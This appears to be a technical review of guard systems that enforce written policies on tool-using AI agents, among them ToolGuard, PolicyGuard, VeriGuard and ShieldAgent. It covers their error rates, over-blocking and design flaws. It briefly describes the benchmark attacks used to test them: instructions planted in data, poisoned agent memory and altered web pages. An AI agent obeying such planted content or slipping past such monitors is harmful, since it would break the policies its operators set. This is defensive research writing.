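ToolGuard improved refusals for every agent, but with it Sonnet 4.6 passed only one more refusal task and eight fewer of the 26 tasks that needed a change. On those 26 tasks, ToolGuard blocked between 74% and 79% of state-changing calls, depending on the agent. Some of these blocks were surely right, for example where the agent had not yet asked for confirmation, so the rate of wrongful blocks is lower. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, but it is the best available evidence on over-blocking by ToolGuard. It suggests that a good agent can perform better without these guards.

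One likely cause is that the guards in this comparison could not see the conversation, but published descriptions of ToolGuard disagree on this. Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history among a guard's inputs, and *PolicyGuide* (2026), a later system, also describes ToolGuard as able to use it. *PolicyGuard* reports that the guards receive no history. The usage examples on the released software's PyPI page, *AI Agents Policy Adherence*, match *PolicyGuard*'s description. They pass the guard a tool's name, its arguments and a way to call other tools, but no messages.

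A guard like that cannot enforce the confirmation clause correctly. A cancellation call looks the same whether or not the customer has confirmed, so the guard must block or allow confirmed and unconfirmed calls alike.

The KAIST researchers count 43 requirements in the airline policy and classify 29 of them as unenforceable by a guard that checks only the tool call's arguments. ToolGuard's guards can also look up records, so that count overstates their limitations. By the researchers' labels, ten of the 29 need only a record lookup, and the other 19 depend on the conversation.

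### Checklists that a model reads

PolicyGuard replaces guard code with a verifier that can use the conversation. A language model sorts the tools into those that change data and those that only read it, then writes a checklist for each tool that changes data. Another model call compares the checklist with the policy and corrects it. Before each change, the verifier reads the checklist, the conversation and the full policy. It marks each item as met or not met and gives a verdict. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what to do next, such as offering insurance before booking.

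When a version of the verifier without a checklist could not read the conversation, none of the 104 attempts at tasks that needed a change succeeded, compared with 26% when it could. The message that accompanies a block also seems to help, since agents needed fewer extra turns to recover than with ToolGuard's fixed error texts.

PolicyGuard's gains come almost entirely from refusals. Pooled over the three agents, the overall improvement on airline tasks is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the change on tasks that needed an action is not (p = 0.564). The paper also reports improvements in the retail and telecom domains, but each is only one more task out of 114.

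The researchers compared the generated checklists with the policy by hand. Of the 43 requirements, the checklists stated 34 exactly and eight partly, and omitted one, the rule that a customer cannot change cabin after flying part of the trip. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy. One number was also wrong, with three free bags allowed instead of four. The verifier also has the original policy, so it can correct such errors, but it is not guaranteed to.

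PolicyGuard still blocked between 36% and 55% of the state-changing calls on tasks that needed a change. In one case, Gemini rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". Checking a call is also slow, with a median wait for approved calls of 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini.

### Duties to act

ToolGuard and PolicyGuard both act only when the agent proposes a call. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that this misses violations in which the policy requires a call and the agent never makes it. PolicyGuide addresses this by tracking the steps of each customer's request from turn to turn and prompting the agent about unfinished steps.

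*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) compiles such duties into rules that compute the missing call. Its system, AgentGuardUtil, checks a voice assistant that operates a car's windows, climate control and navigation. At the start of a conversation, a language model reads the car's policy and sorts its clauses into types, such as prohibitions, confirmations and automatic actions. The model also puts rules into executable form where it can.

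In the researchers' example, the policy tells the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The compiled rule has five parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool that triggers the rule | `set_air_conditioning` |
| Tool that supplies the facts | `get_vehicle_window_positions` |
| Values to examine | The position of each window |
| Test | Greater than 20 |
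| Call that the agent then owes | `open_close_window`, with that window and position 0 |

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The agent drafts a single call to turn on the air conditioning. Before anything runs, the system estimates the state of the car after the draft and applies the rule to it. It then removes any calls that the agent has already made or included in the draft:

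missing calls = calls the rules require in the estimated state − calls already made − calls in the draft

The system sends the two remaining calls, one for each front window, back to the agent with their arguments filled in and the measurements that justify them. Once the agent has added both, the estimated window positions are zero and the draft passes. Because the system checks the estimated state, it also catches problems that the draft itself would cause. If the agent proposed opening every window to 50% while turning on the air conditioning, the system would require it to close them all.

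A rule becomes active only when its triggering tool appears in the draft or the earlier calls, so this covers duties that accompany another action but can miss duties with no such trigger. For instance, the airline policy requires the agent to transfer a customer to a human if the customer wants to cancel a booking after flying part of it. A rule triggered by `cancel_reservation` would not fire when the agent correctly refuses to cancel, because the agent never proposes that call.

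Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition on CAR-bench, a test environment for in-car assistants, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. On 30 hidden tasks with three attempts each, the system completed 16 tasks in all three attempts and 24 in at least one, compared with 15 and 20 for the organisers' baseline. Its average success rate over single attempts was 66.7%, compared with 60.0% for the baseline.

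These gains are small for 30 tasks, and they come from the whole system. Besides the duty rules, it has 25 other checks, such as whether the agent has invented an identifier, and a language model that reviews doubtful findings. The researchers published no results for the system without the duty rules, so the rules' contribution is unknown. The system also used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2, which is slow for a driver's simple request, such as closing a window.

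Bouchekir and colleagues attribute much of the remaining inconsistency to clauses that have no executable rule. For these clauses, the checks flag nothing and the agent's drafts vary from one attempt to the next. They want to compile more of the policy into executable rules.

### Code with a proof

ToolGuard's tests cover only the cases that the model generated. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) aims to establish that a guard is correct for every possible input. It starts from a security request in plain language and a description of the agent. A language model lists the ambiguities in the request for the user to resolve, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. The model then writes a Python guard and, separately, a contract made up of preconditions, which must hold before the guard runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards.

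After a round of ordinary tests, a program verifier called Nagini attempts to prove the statement

{preconditions} guard {postconditions}

which means that whenever the guard starts with the preconditions true, it finishes with the postconditions true. For the cancellation policy, a postcondition could be that the guard never approves a call unless one of the four grounds for cancelling holds. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, and the model revises the code or the contract.

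The proof shows that the code satisfies the contract, but not that the contract matches the policy. If the model left business class out of the permitted grounds, Nagini could still verify a guard that wrongly blocks business customers. The model may also change the contract after a failed proof, so it could get the proof to pass by weakening the contract. Miculicich and colleagues say that a person must check that the constraints match the user's intent. A language model also still extracts the guard's arguments from the agent's text at run time, and the proof does not cover whether it does so correctly.

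The researchers tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to misdirect agents, for example by planting instructions in data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1% of its tasks. With VeriGuard, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. A language model that judged each action directly, without generated code, also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

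Much of VeriGuard's advantage may come from how it handles a blocked tool call. The agent completed 44.6% of its tasks when VeriGuard only stopped the call, and 63.3% when it also explained the violation and asked for a new plan. Formal verification made no measurable difference to security, because successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the researchers added it.

Miculicich and colleagues also tested VeriGuard on the two datasets from GuardAgent. With GPT-4o, it was right on every hospital question and on 95.1% of the web tasks, ahead of GuardAgent with the older GPT-4 on both. On the web tasks, it caught 99% of the violations with a precision of 91.3%, so about one block in eleven stopped something permitted. Miculicich and colleagues consider that a reasonable trade-off for security, but an airline might not if the wrongly blocked requests came from paying customers.

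### Guardrail prompts from design documents

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) generates instructions for another language model and attaches them to the agent's inputs and outputs instead of its tools. The instructions come from product requirements, technical designs and prompts in the source code. These documents describe what an application is for, and the system treats everything outside that purpose as forbidden.

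A language model picks out the sentences that set limits and sorts them into permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs. Another model checks the sorting, and the system adds any relevant examples from the documents. For a human resources assistant, a sentence restricting it to resolved cases from one portal becomes a permitted input, and a sentence about flagging articles that identify employees becomes a forbidden output.

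The system then writes two prompts, one to check what users send and another to check what the assistant replies. A small, fast model can apply them while the assistant runs. For example, it would accept a request to update an address in the personnel system but block a message that contains the address itself.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested this on the human resources assistant and one for a security operations team. Security engineers wrote the gold sets. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models they tried, found 53.3% of the requirements for the first assistant and 19.4% for the second, with F1 scores of 60.0% and 22.6%. The other three models with published scores found at most 17.8% for either assistant.

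Kholkar and Ahuja tested the finished prompts on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per assistant. GPT-4o classified 68–73% correctly, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B 59–66%. The researchers argue that this is a useful first line of defence that blocks many bad requests. But they report only overall accuracy, so the errors could be missed violations, wrongly blocked employees, or both.

### Where a person reviews the output

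The engineers at Pure Storage can approve the prompts, reject them or ask for changes. They asked for changes to both sets, and the company deployed them after what Kholkar and Ahuja call minimal edits. Such small edits are surprising given the low recall of the extraction step, unless the reviewers mostly corrected the existing text. Missing requirements are hard to notice when reading a finished prompt.

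ToolGuard's review screen displays the policy document for each tool and highlights the sentences the model has used, so the reviewer can see which passages have no requirement attached and add any that are missing. The reviewer can also edit the examples before they become tests, and read the final code. According to the PyPI page, the developers kept the two stages apart because the model's output varies and a person should correct it before any code depends on it.

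The software has since become available to more people through Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. Langflow (2026) described the feature in May, and Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents it. Users type their rules, connect the agent's tools and run the component in "Generate" mode. They then read and edit the resulting Python in a side panel, and switch to "Guard" mode to enforce it.

Generate mode runs both stages together, so the obvious time for review is after the code has been generated, although the intermediate requirements remain available in the project folder. Langflow also recommends short, self-contained rules that a program can check from a call's arguments or from stored data. Such rules are quite different from a handbook, so the user has to do much of the extraction.

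Even a rule like that can need interpretation. Langflow's example is a clinic with the policy "Only Gold customers are eligible for a 10% discount on all doctor appointments". A guard should clearly block a discounted booking for a Silver customer. It should also block a full-price booking for a Gold customer if "eligible" means that the clinic must give the discount, but not if it means that the clinic may. The person approving the code has to know which meaning is intended.

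## Giving rules weights: ShieldAgent's probabilistic rule circuits

ToolGuard's code blocks a call whenever any rule fails, so a single misread clause can block calls for every customer it applies to. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, ICML 2025) instead gives each rule a numerical weight. Breaking a high-weight rule blocks the action, but the system can allow an action that breaks a low-weight rule. Chen, Kang and Li took the weights from R2-Guard, which two of them had built for a simpler task.

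### R2-Guard

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) checks the text that goes into or comes out of a chatbot. Ordinary classifiers first estimate how likely the text is to fall into categories such as self-harm and violence. R2-Guard then combines these estimates using 52 predefined rules. Thirty-five of the rules link a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe", and the other 17 link categories to each other, as in "intent to self-harm implies self-harm".

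A Markov logic network does the combining. It considers every possible way of assigning true or false to the variables. Each assignment is a "world", and its value is

value = probability according to the classifiers × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold)

Suppose the classifiers give 0.45 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. The rule fails only in the world where the text concerns self-harm but is safe. It multiplies the values of the other three worlds by exp(2), about 7.39.

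| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability according to the classifiers | Rule holds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216 | Yes | 1.60 |
| True | False | 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.234 | No | 0.23 |
| False | True | 0.55 × 0.48 = 0.264 | Yes | 1.95 |
| False | False | 0.55 × 0.52 = 0.286 | Yes | 2.11 |

The two unsafe worlds account for 3.55 of the 5.89 total, so the probability that the text is unsafe rises from 0.48 to 0.60. In Kang and Li's own example, the full set of rules raises it from 0.48 to 0.63.

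The number of worlds doubles with every variable, so R2-Guard can use a probabilistic circuit, which groups related categories and processes one group at a time. Twenty variables have about a million worlds, but four groups of five have only 4 × 32 = 128. In Kang and Li's tests, the circuits were as accurate as the full network and took about 6% of the time.

The rules between categories contributed most of the improvement. Kang and Li measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, on six datasets. Taking the highest classifier score gave an average of 0.833. Adding the rules that link categories to the verdict raised this to 0.841, and then adding the rules between categories raised it to 0.882.

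### From a handbook to temporal rules

ShieldAgent protects agents that work on websites, and it takes its rules from policy documents such as GitLab's company handbook and the AI Act. GPT-4o first copies each policy into a form with four fields. Chen and colleagues give this example from GitLab:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy description | Users must not access, modify, delete or spread confidential information without authorisation |
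| Scope | All GitLab and user data handled through GitLab's services |
| Term definition | "Confidential information", explained as unauthorised access to protected data, or its unauthorised modification or dissemination |
| Reference | GitLab's acceptable use policy |

A second prompt turns the form into rules. Each rule has a set of predicates, a description in plain language, a logical formula and a type. The formula for deletion is

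(is_confidential_data AND NOT is_authorized_user) IMPLIES NOT delete_data

so an agent must not delete confidential data for a user who lacks authorisation. The rule places no limit on other deletions.

Even this showcase example has two mistakes. The list of predicates contains `user_authorized`, but the formula uses `is_authorized_user`, which isn't in the list. NOMOS would catch this when it compared the rule with its vocabulary. The definition of "confidential information" is a harder problem. It describes the misuse of protected data, not the data itself, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular file is confidential.

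`delete_data` is an action predicate, which identifies what the agent is about to do. The other two are state predicates, which describe the circumstances. An action rule constrains an action. ShieldAgent also has physical rules, which relate state predicates to each other. Under one of them, private information counts as "red data", a category in GitLab's classification.

Chen and colleagues chose linear temporal logic over finite traces as the language for their rules. A trace is the sequence of steps in one run of the agent. The logic adds four operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies", which could be used for deletions as follows:

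| Operator | Meaning | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Always (□) | True at every step | □(delete_data → user_authorized): every deletion has authorisation |
| Sometimes (◇) | True at one step or more | ◇ notify_owner: the agent notifies the owner at some point |
| Next (○) | True at the following step | □(delete_data → ○ write_log): a log entry follows each deletion |
| Until (U) | One condition stays true until another becomes true | (¬delete_data) U user_authorized: no deletion before authorisation |

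These operators can express policies about the order of events, but they are easy to misuse. Chen and colleagues define "until" so that the second condition must eventually become true. The last rule in the table would therefore fail if the user refused authorisation and the agent properly deleted nothing. Adding "or the agent never deletes anything" to the rule would allow this case. A guard can't classify the "sometimes" rule as broken until the run ends, because the agent may still notify the owner.

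The extracted rules that Chen and colleagues print are all if-then statements about a single moment, like the deletion rule, and none uses a temporal operator. The ShieldAgent paper therefore leaves open how well the system extracts policies about the order of events and how often it needs to. Kang and Li acknowledge that R2-Guard cannot handle temporal rules.

### Refining and grouping the rules

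The initial rules may be inaccurate or too vague to check, so GPT-4o revises them in two alternating stages. In the first stage, it corrects formulas that don't match their policies, rewrites predicates that a guard could not observe, and splits compound rules.

Revising every rule extracted from a large handbook takes a lot of work, so ShieldAgent can start with the rules that look vaguest. It converts each predicate's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of other predicates of the same type. A predicate's vagueness score is its average similarity to the k predicates closest to it, and a rule's score is the highest score among its predicates. With k = 3, a predicate whose closest neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8, and a rule that combines it with a predicate scoring 0.5 also scores 0.8.

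A specific predicate should have an embedding that differs from those of the other predicates. This is only a rough guide, since `delete_file` and `delete_project` are both quite specific but probably have similar embeddings. However, the score only determines the order in which rules are considered, and GPT-4o still decides whether each one needs revision.

In the second stage, ShieldAgent groups similar predicates and GPT-4o merges duplicates. The two stages repeat until nothing changes or the budget runs out. On the GitLab policies, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the rules' vagueness over the iterations, so the same model revised the rules and judged the result. A concrete rule can also misstate its policy. For example, GPT-4o could replace "confidential data" with "files marked confidential" to make the rule easier to check, but the rule would then miss confidential files that aren't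 marked. Chen and colleagues say that human experts may review the final rules, but they don't report any results from such a review.

ShieldAgent then builds one circuit for each action. It connects state predicates that occur in the same rule or have similar meanings, and divides them into clusters. The circuit for `delete_data` contains every cluster in which at least one rule mentions deletion. When the agent attempts to delete something, ShieldAgent can ignore clusters that are only about other actions, such as buying products.

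### From a proposed action to true and false

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete a GitLab project. ShieldAgent identifies the action as `delete_data`, retrieves the circuit, and searches its memory for similar checks that worked before. It uses these as examples to write a plan for finding the value of each state predicate.

The plan can use four operations. "Search" retrieves information from earlier steps, such as the user's permissions. "Binary-check" answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the project contains confidential data. "Detect" sends text, images or other media to a moderation service, and "formal verify" runs code that tests a rule. Chen and colleagues trained two small models to do the searches and binary checks.

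ShieldAgent marks each state predicate true or false before it applies the rule weights, so the weighting doesn't reflect any uncertainty in the evidence. R2-Guard, by contrast, keeps its classifiers' probabilities. If ShieldAgent's binary check wrongly marks a confidential project as not confidential, the deletion rule counts as satisfied and its weight makes no difference.

### What a weight does

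Once the facts are fixed, only two worlds remain: the agent acts or it doesn't. ShieldAgent gives each the probability

P(world) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold)

where Z is the number that makes the two probabilities add up to 1. It allows the action if

P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the operator chooses.

Suppose the project is confidential, the user has no authorisation, and the deletion rule has a weight of 2. If the agent deletes the project, the rule fails and the exponential is exp(0) = 1. If it doesn't, the rule holds and the exponential is exp(2) ≈ 7.39. So

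P(act) = 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12

P(not act) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

and the difference is −0.76. With ε at zero, or slightly below it, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion.

The same calculation for any weight w gives

P(act) − P(not act) = (1 − exp(w)) / (1 + exp(w)) = −tanh(w/2)

If the action breaks several prohibitions, w is the sum of their weights. A rule that holds in both worlds multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

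The threshold determines which violations the system tolerates. If ε = −0.1, ShieldAgent allows an action when tanh(w/2) is at most 0.1, so the weight w can be up to about 0.2. An agent could break a rule with a weight of 0.15 and proceed. Breaking two such rules together would give a combined weight of 0.3 and a score of about −0.15, so the system would block the action.

A positive ε causes a different problem: it blocks compliant actions when all the rules are prohibitions, as the deletion rule and the other printed examples are. A prohibition holds in both worlds if the agent complies, so a compliant action scores exactly zero, which is below any positive threshold. Chen and colleagues advise a higher ε where safety is more critical, but with prohibitions alone, any value above zero is too high. They don't report the value they used.

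The calculation changes if a rule favours an action, so that the agent breaks it by not acting. Such a rule can outweigh a prohibition:

| Situation | Score | ε = −0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a prohibition of weight 2 | −0.76 | Block | Block | Block |
| Breaks a prohibition of weight 0.15 | −0.07 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Breaks nothing, and only prohibitions apply | 0 | Allow | Allow | Block |
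| Breaks a prohibition of weight 2, but a rule of weight 3 favours the action | 0.46 | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Rules that favour an action can arise by mistake. The prompt for writing formulas includes an example for GPT-4o that translates "only authorized users can access personal data" as a rule that authorisation and a legitimate need together imply access. This is backwards, because the sentence means that access implies authorisation, and it doesn't mention a legitimate need. If the mistranslation were the only rule, an unauthorised user's request would score zero, so ShieldAgent would allow it at ε = 0. An authorised user with a legitimate need would break the rule by not opening the data.

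This translation would keep unauthorised users out if ε were positive, since only authorised access would then score high enough. But the same threshold would block every action that no rule favours, however harmless. "Only" is common in policies, so GPT-4o may have copied this pattern many times unless the refinement stage corrected it.

Physical rules also don't affect the final decision under this formula, because they contain no action and so have the same value in both worlds and cancel. Chen and colleagues state that such rules make the system more robust when it gets a predicate wrong. That is plausible in R2-Guard, where the facts remain uncertain and rules between categories can shift the probabilities of those facts. In ShieldAgent's published formula, every state predicate already has a value, so a physical rule cannot correct an error.

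### How training can remove a useful rule

ShieldAgent starts with random weights and adjusts them using examples labelled safe or unsafe, which may be real or simulated. For an example with the score P(act) − P(not act), the published training loss is

loss = max(0, −y × score)

where y is 1 for a safe action and −1 for an unsafe one. Training changes the weights to make the average loss as small as possible.

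In some examples, an action breaks one prohibition and no other rule. If that rule's weight w is positive, the score is negative. The loss is then zero for an unsafe action, so the example does not increase the weight. For a safe action, which the rule has flagged by mistake, the loss is tanh(w/2), and training reduces the weight. If the weight falls below zero, training on the unsafe examples raises it again. The average loss over these examples is lowest at a weight of exactly zero, even if the rule was right in 99 of 100 cases.

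A prohibition with no false alarms keeps its random starting weight if that weight is positive. So the size of a weight is a weak indicator of a rule's importance or reliability, although Chen and colleagues intend it to represent importance. At ε = −0.1, training could also push a mostly accurate rule's weight below 0.2, where the system no longer enforces the rule.

R2-Guard uses cross-entropy, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. With ShieldAgent's formula, this loss would give a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to a rule that was right in 90% of cases, and about 4.6 to one that was right in 99%. Chen and colleagues may have used a different loss from the one they printed, but they publish no learned weights that would show whether they did.

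### Results on recorded runs

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, ShieldAgent-Bench, from tasks on six web applications: a shop, a content management system, Reddit, GitLab, a map service and a customer database. They recorded a web agent completing tasks safely, then attacked it to make it break a policy. One attack planted misleading examples in the agent's memory, and the other altered elements of the web page. Human annotators reviewed the labels and the list of violated policies for each run.

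The paper gives inconsistent figures for the benchmark's size. The main text describes 960 instructions and 3,110 unsafe runs, but an appendix table lists 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe runs, or 3,110 in total. The main text also pairs each instruction with one safe run and two unsafe ones, while the appendix pairs it with one of each. The appendix is more likely to be right about the total, since it breaks the figure down by website.

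The researchers compared ShieldAgent with three other guards, all using GPT-4o. The first received the whole policy and gave a verdict directly. The second, "rule traversal", asked GPT-4o about each rule in turn and flagged the run if any rule seemed broken. The third was GuardAgent, by Xiang and colleagues. These are the averages over the two kinds of attack:

| Guard | Accuracy (%) | False positives (%) | Rule recall (%) | GPT-4o queries | Seconds per run |
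|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 74.6 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule traversal | 81.8 | 16.6 | 72.0 | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1 | 12.5 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1 | 4.8 | 90.1 | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent is clearly the most accurate and has the fewest false positives. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, these figures imply that it missed about 13% of the unsafe runs and GuardAgent missed about 21%.

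The reported gain of 11.3% is relative, comparing ShieldAgent's average of 91.05% with 81.8% for rule traversal. Chen and colleagues call rule traversal the best baseline, but GuardAgent's average is higher. Against GuardAgent, the gain is about 8 percentage points, or 9.6% relative. The reported reductions of 64.7% in queries and 58.2% in time also use rule traversal as the baseline. Some of the reduction in queries comes from using the two small models, because only calls to commercial models such as GPT-4o are counted.

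ShieldAgent also did best on three existing benchmarks. Its accuracy was 91.1% on ST-WebAgentBench, 94.1% on VWA-Adv and 86.9% on AgentHarm, compared with 84.0%, 89.9% and 78.4% for GuardAgent. Those benchmarks supplied only task instructions, so Chen and colleagues had to add the policies and recorded runs themselves. According to the caption for the detailed AgentHarm results, the numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1 in an alternating pattern, but no reason is given. A change of 0.1 would not affect the ranking, but the printed figures are evidently not the measured ones.

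Chen and colleagues report no ablations (tests that remove or replace one component at a time). Giving every rule equal weight would show whether learning the weights helped, and making every rule absolute would show whether soft weights reduced false positives. Without such tests, ShieldAgent's advantage over GuardAgent could equally come from the specially trained models, the memory of past checks or the refinement of the rules.

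### Compliance while the agent works

In a separate test, the guards checked a web agent's actions as it worked and gave it feedback. Chen and colleagues measured how many of the successfully completed tasks also complied with policy:

| Website | No guard (%) | GuardAgent (%) | ShieldAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |
| Content management | 53.2 | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| Reddit | 45.9 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
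| GitLab | 22.8 | 36.1 | 50.7 |
| Maps | 67.9 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| Customer database | 36.0 | 40.6 | 55.9 |

Compliance improved most on GitLab, where it more than doubled, but about half of the completed tasks there still broke a policy. On average across the six sites, more than a third of completed tasks broke a policy.

The measure leaves out tasks that the agent failed to complete, and the paper gives no completion rates. If an unguarded agent completes 100 tasks, 23 in compliance, a guard that blocks too much might reduce this to 40 completed tasks, 20 in compliance. The compliance rate would rise from 23% to 50%, while the number of tasks completed in compliance would fall from 23 to 20. ShieldAgent's low false positive rate on recorded runs makes this less likely, but a live agent can also fail a task because it doesn't recover from a justified block.

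### What the 90.1% recall measures

The abstract reports "a high recall of 90.1%" for detecting broken rules, not for extracting rules from policy documents. For each recorded run, the benchmark lists the rules that the agent broke, and the recall is the share of these that ShieldAgent reported.

The rules on that list came from the extraction pipeline. Chen and colleagues designed each attack to violate at least one extracted policy, and they gave every guard the same policies. If GPT-4o had overlooked half of the GitLab handbook, no attack would have targeted the missing half, and recall could still have been 90.1%. If it had misread a clause, the benchmark could have given guards credit for enforcing the misreading. The annotators reviewed labels and violations for each run, which could have exposed some bad rules, but the paper doesn't describe anyone checking the full set of rules against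 the documents.

The figure therefore doesn't measure coverage or faithfulness. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that their pipeline is effective at "both rule extraction and rigorous verification", but it supports only the verification claim. Low rule recall would be a serious weakness in a guard that has to explain its decisions, and the direct verdict's 31.5% shows that a guard can often classify a run correctly without identifying the rule.

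Some rules may not come from a policy document. One of the printed examples requires information sent to the user to match its source, to prevent invented facts. The rule's reference field contains only "empirical_policy", while the references for the deletion rule and a rule on illegal content point to the GitLab handbook. The benchmark's risk categories also include agents stuck in loops, which a handbook for human staff is unlikely to mention. Adding such rules is sensible, but it would mean that the benchmark's total of 1,080 rules isn't a count of those the pipeline extracted from documents.

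### Should a rule be negotiable?

Chen and colleagues argue for soft weights because some extracted rules will be wrong, and treating them all as absolute would cause too many false alarms. The problem grows with the number of rules. If an action has to pass 20 rules and each has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Rule traversal, which flags a run after a single reported violation, had the most false positives in their tests. But it also lacked ShieldAgent's tools and trained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weights.

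R2-Guard provides a more direct test, and its results are less favourable to learned weights. Kang and Li gave every rule the same fixed weight and measured performance on one dataset:

| Weight of every rule | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.931 |
| 1,000 | 0.928 |
| Learned from simulated data | 0.927 |

A rule with a weight of 1,000 is effectively absolute, and it worked as well as one with a learned weight. In another experiment, Kang and Li found that learning the weights helped, but they compared learned weights with a fixed weight of 1, which is probably too low. They attribute the result in the table to including only truly useful rules. Rules extracted by a language model are less reliable, so soft weights might help more with those, but neither paper tests this.

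Soft weights can turn a legal prohibition into one consideration among several. ShieldAgent returns both a verdict and a list of broken rules, so it could report that an action violates a policy and still label it safe. A company could not defend breaking the law by saying the rule had a low weight. The policy's author presumably meant "must not" literally, and the document does not specify how much a violation should count.

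A single weight also combines how likely the rule is to be a mistranslation with how much harm a violation would do, so a reviewer who sees a low weight can't tell whether the rule is doubtful or unimportant. Checking a doubtful rule against its clause and correcting it is better than giving it a low weight. An organisation could also make rules absolute once a person has approved them, and use finite weights only for the rest. ShieldAgent's formula allows this because an absolute rule is one with an infinite weight.

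### Uncertain facts and fixed rules

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues from Google and two universities keep the rules absolute and attach probabilities to the facts instead. They classify ShieldAgent with the deterministic systems. This is fair with regard to the facts, because ShieldAgent treats each state predicate as either true or false when it applies the rules.

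Their paper, from June 2026, shows why this matters using the example of a policy against sending a company's secrets to an outside service. An agent's request depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives the first a 0.45 probability of containing a secret and the second 0.25. A guard that rounds each to true or false at 0.5 would treat both as free of secrets. But if the two are independent, the probability that at least one contains a secret is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If at most one of them can contain a secret, it is 0.70.

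The system calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the estimates, without assuming how the facts are related. In another example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends the output to an outside vendor. The probability is 0.9 that file A is sensitive, 0.2 that file B is sensitive, and 0.1 that the redaction tool fails. The output is sensitive if B was sensitive, or if A was sensitive and redaction failed.

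Treating the facts as independent gives

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, so the first probability is 0.1. If this never happens when B is sensitive, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one, but would let it through if it calculated the risk by assuming independence.

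Finding the exact worst case takes too long for large problems, because the number of combinations doubles with every fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that tracks only individual facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the risk it calculates is never below the true worst case. The approximation can therefore block some acceptable actions, but if the rules and estimates are right, it never allows an action whose worst-case risk exceeds the threshold.

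The estimates can come from calibrated classifiers or from testing the tools. If a redaction tool had no failures in 100 trials, the method would set its failure rate at about 3%, the 95% upper confidence limit, rather than zero. This assumes that the trials resemble real use and that an attacker cannot make the tool fail more often.

The researchers tested the system on recorded runs of agents using command lines and other tools. With the risk threshold set at 0.2, it blocked every action above that threshold and no others. On the command-line runs, a guard that rounded each fact to true or false caught 71.6% of the risky actions, and one that assumed independence caught 60.0%. Checks averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, compared with ShieldAgent's 32 seconds for a whole run, although the systems do different work.

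These results show that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but they don't show that the system stops real leaks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities at random and compared the approximation with the exact worst case. They left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact calculation became too slow. They also warn that over a long run the upper limit can approach 1 even if every individual risk is small, and the guard would then block nearly everything.

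Unlike ShieldAgent, this approach leaves a prohibition intact and gives it no weight. The operator decides how much risk of breaking it to accept when the facts are unclear. But people wrote the rules in advance, along with a description of how each tool handles sensitive data. A copying command, for example, makes the copy as sensitive as the original. The system does not extract rules from policy documents, so it avoids the uncertain extraction that led Chen and colleagues to use weights.

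Some commands in the tests run other commands inside them, and the researchers had to model these by hand. This manual work has limits, because an agent that writes its own scripts could do things that nobody has described in advance. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that future systems could generate such descriptions automatically and include their uncertainty in the calculation.

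## Translating policies into formal languages that have their own checkers

Most of the systems described so far generate Python or use their own rule format. A builder can instead have the language model write in an existing policy language that comes with a checker, a program that analyses rules before they take effect. The checker finds syntax errors, references to tools that don't exist, contradictions, and rules that can never apply. Unlike a set of tests, it can cover every possible request.

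Several groups have chosen Cedar, a language that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, developed for access control. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action. For the fictional airline, this rule would allow business class cancellations:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel_reservation", resource)
when { resource.cabin == "business" };
```

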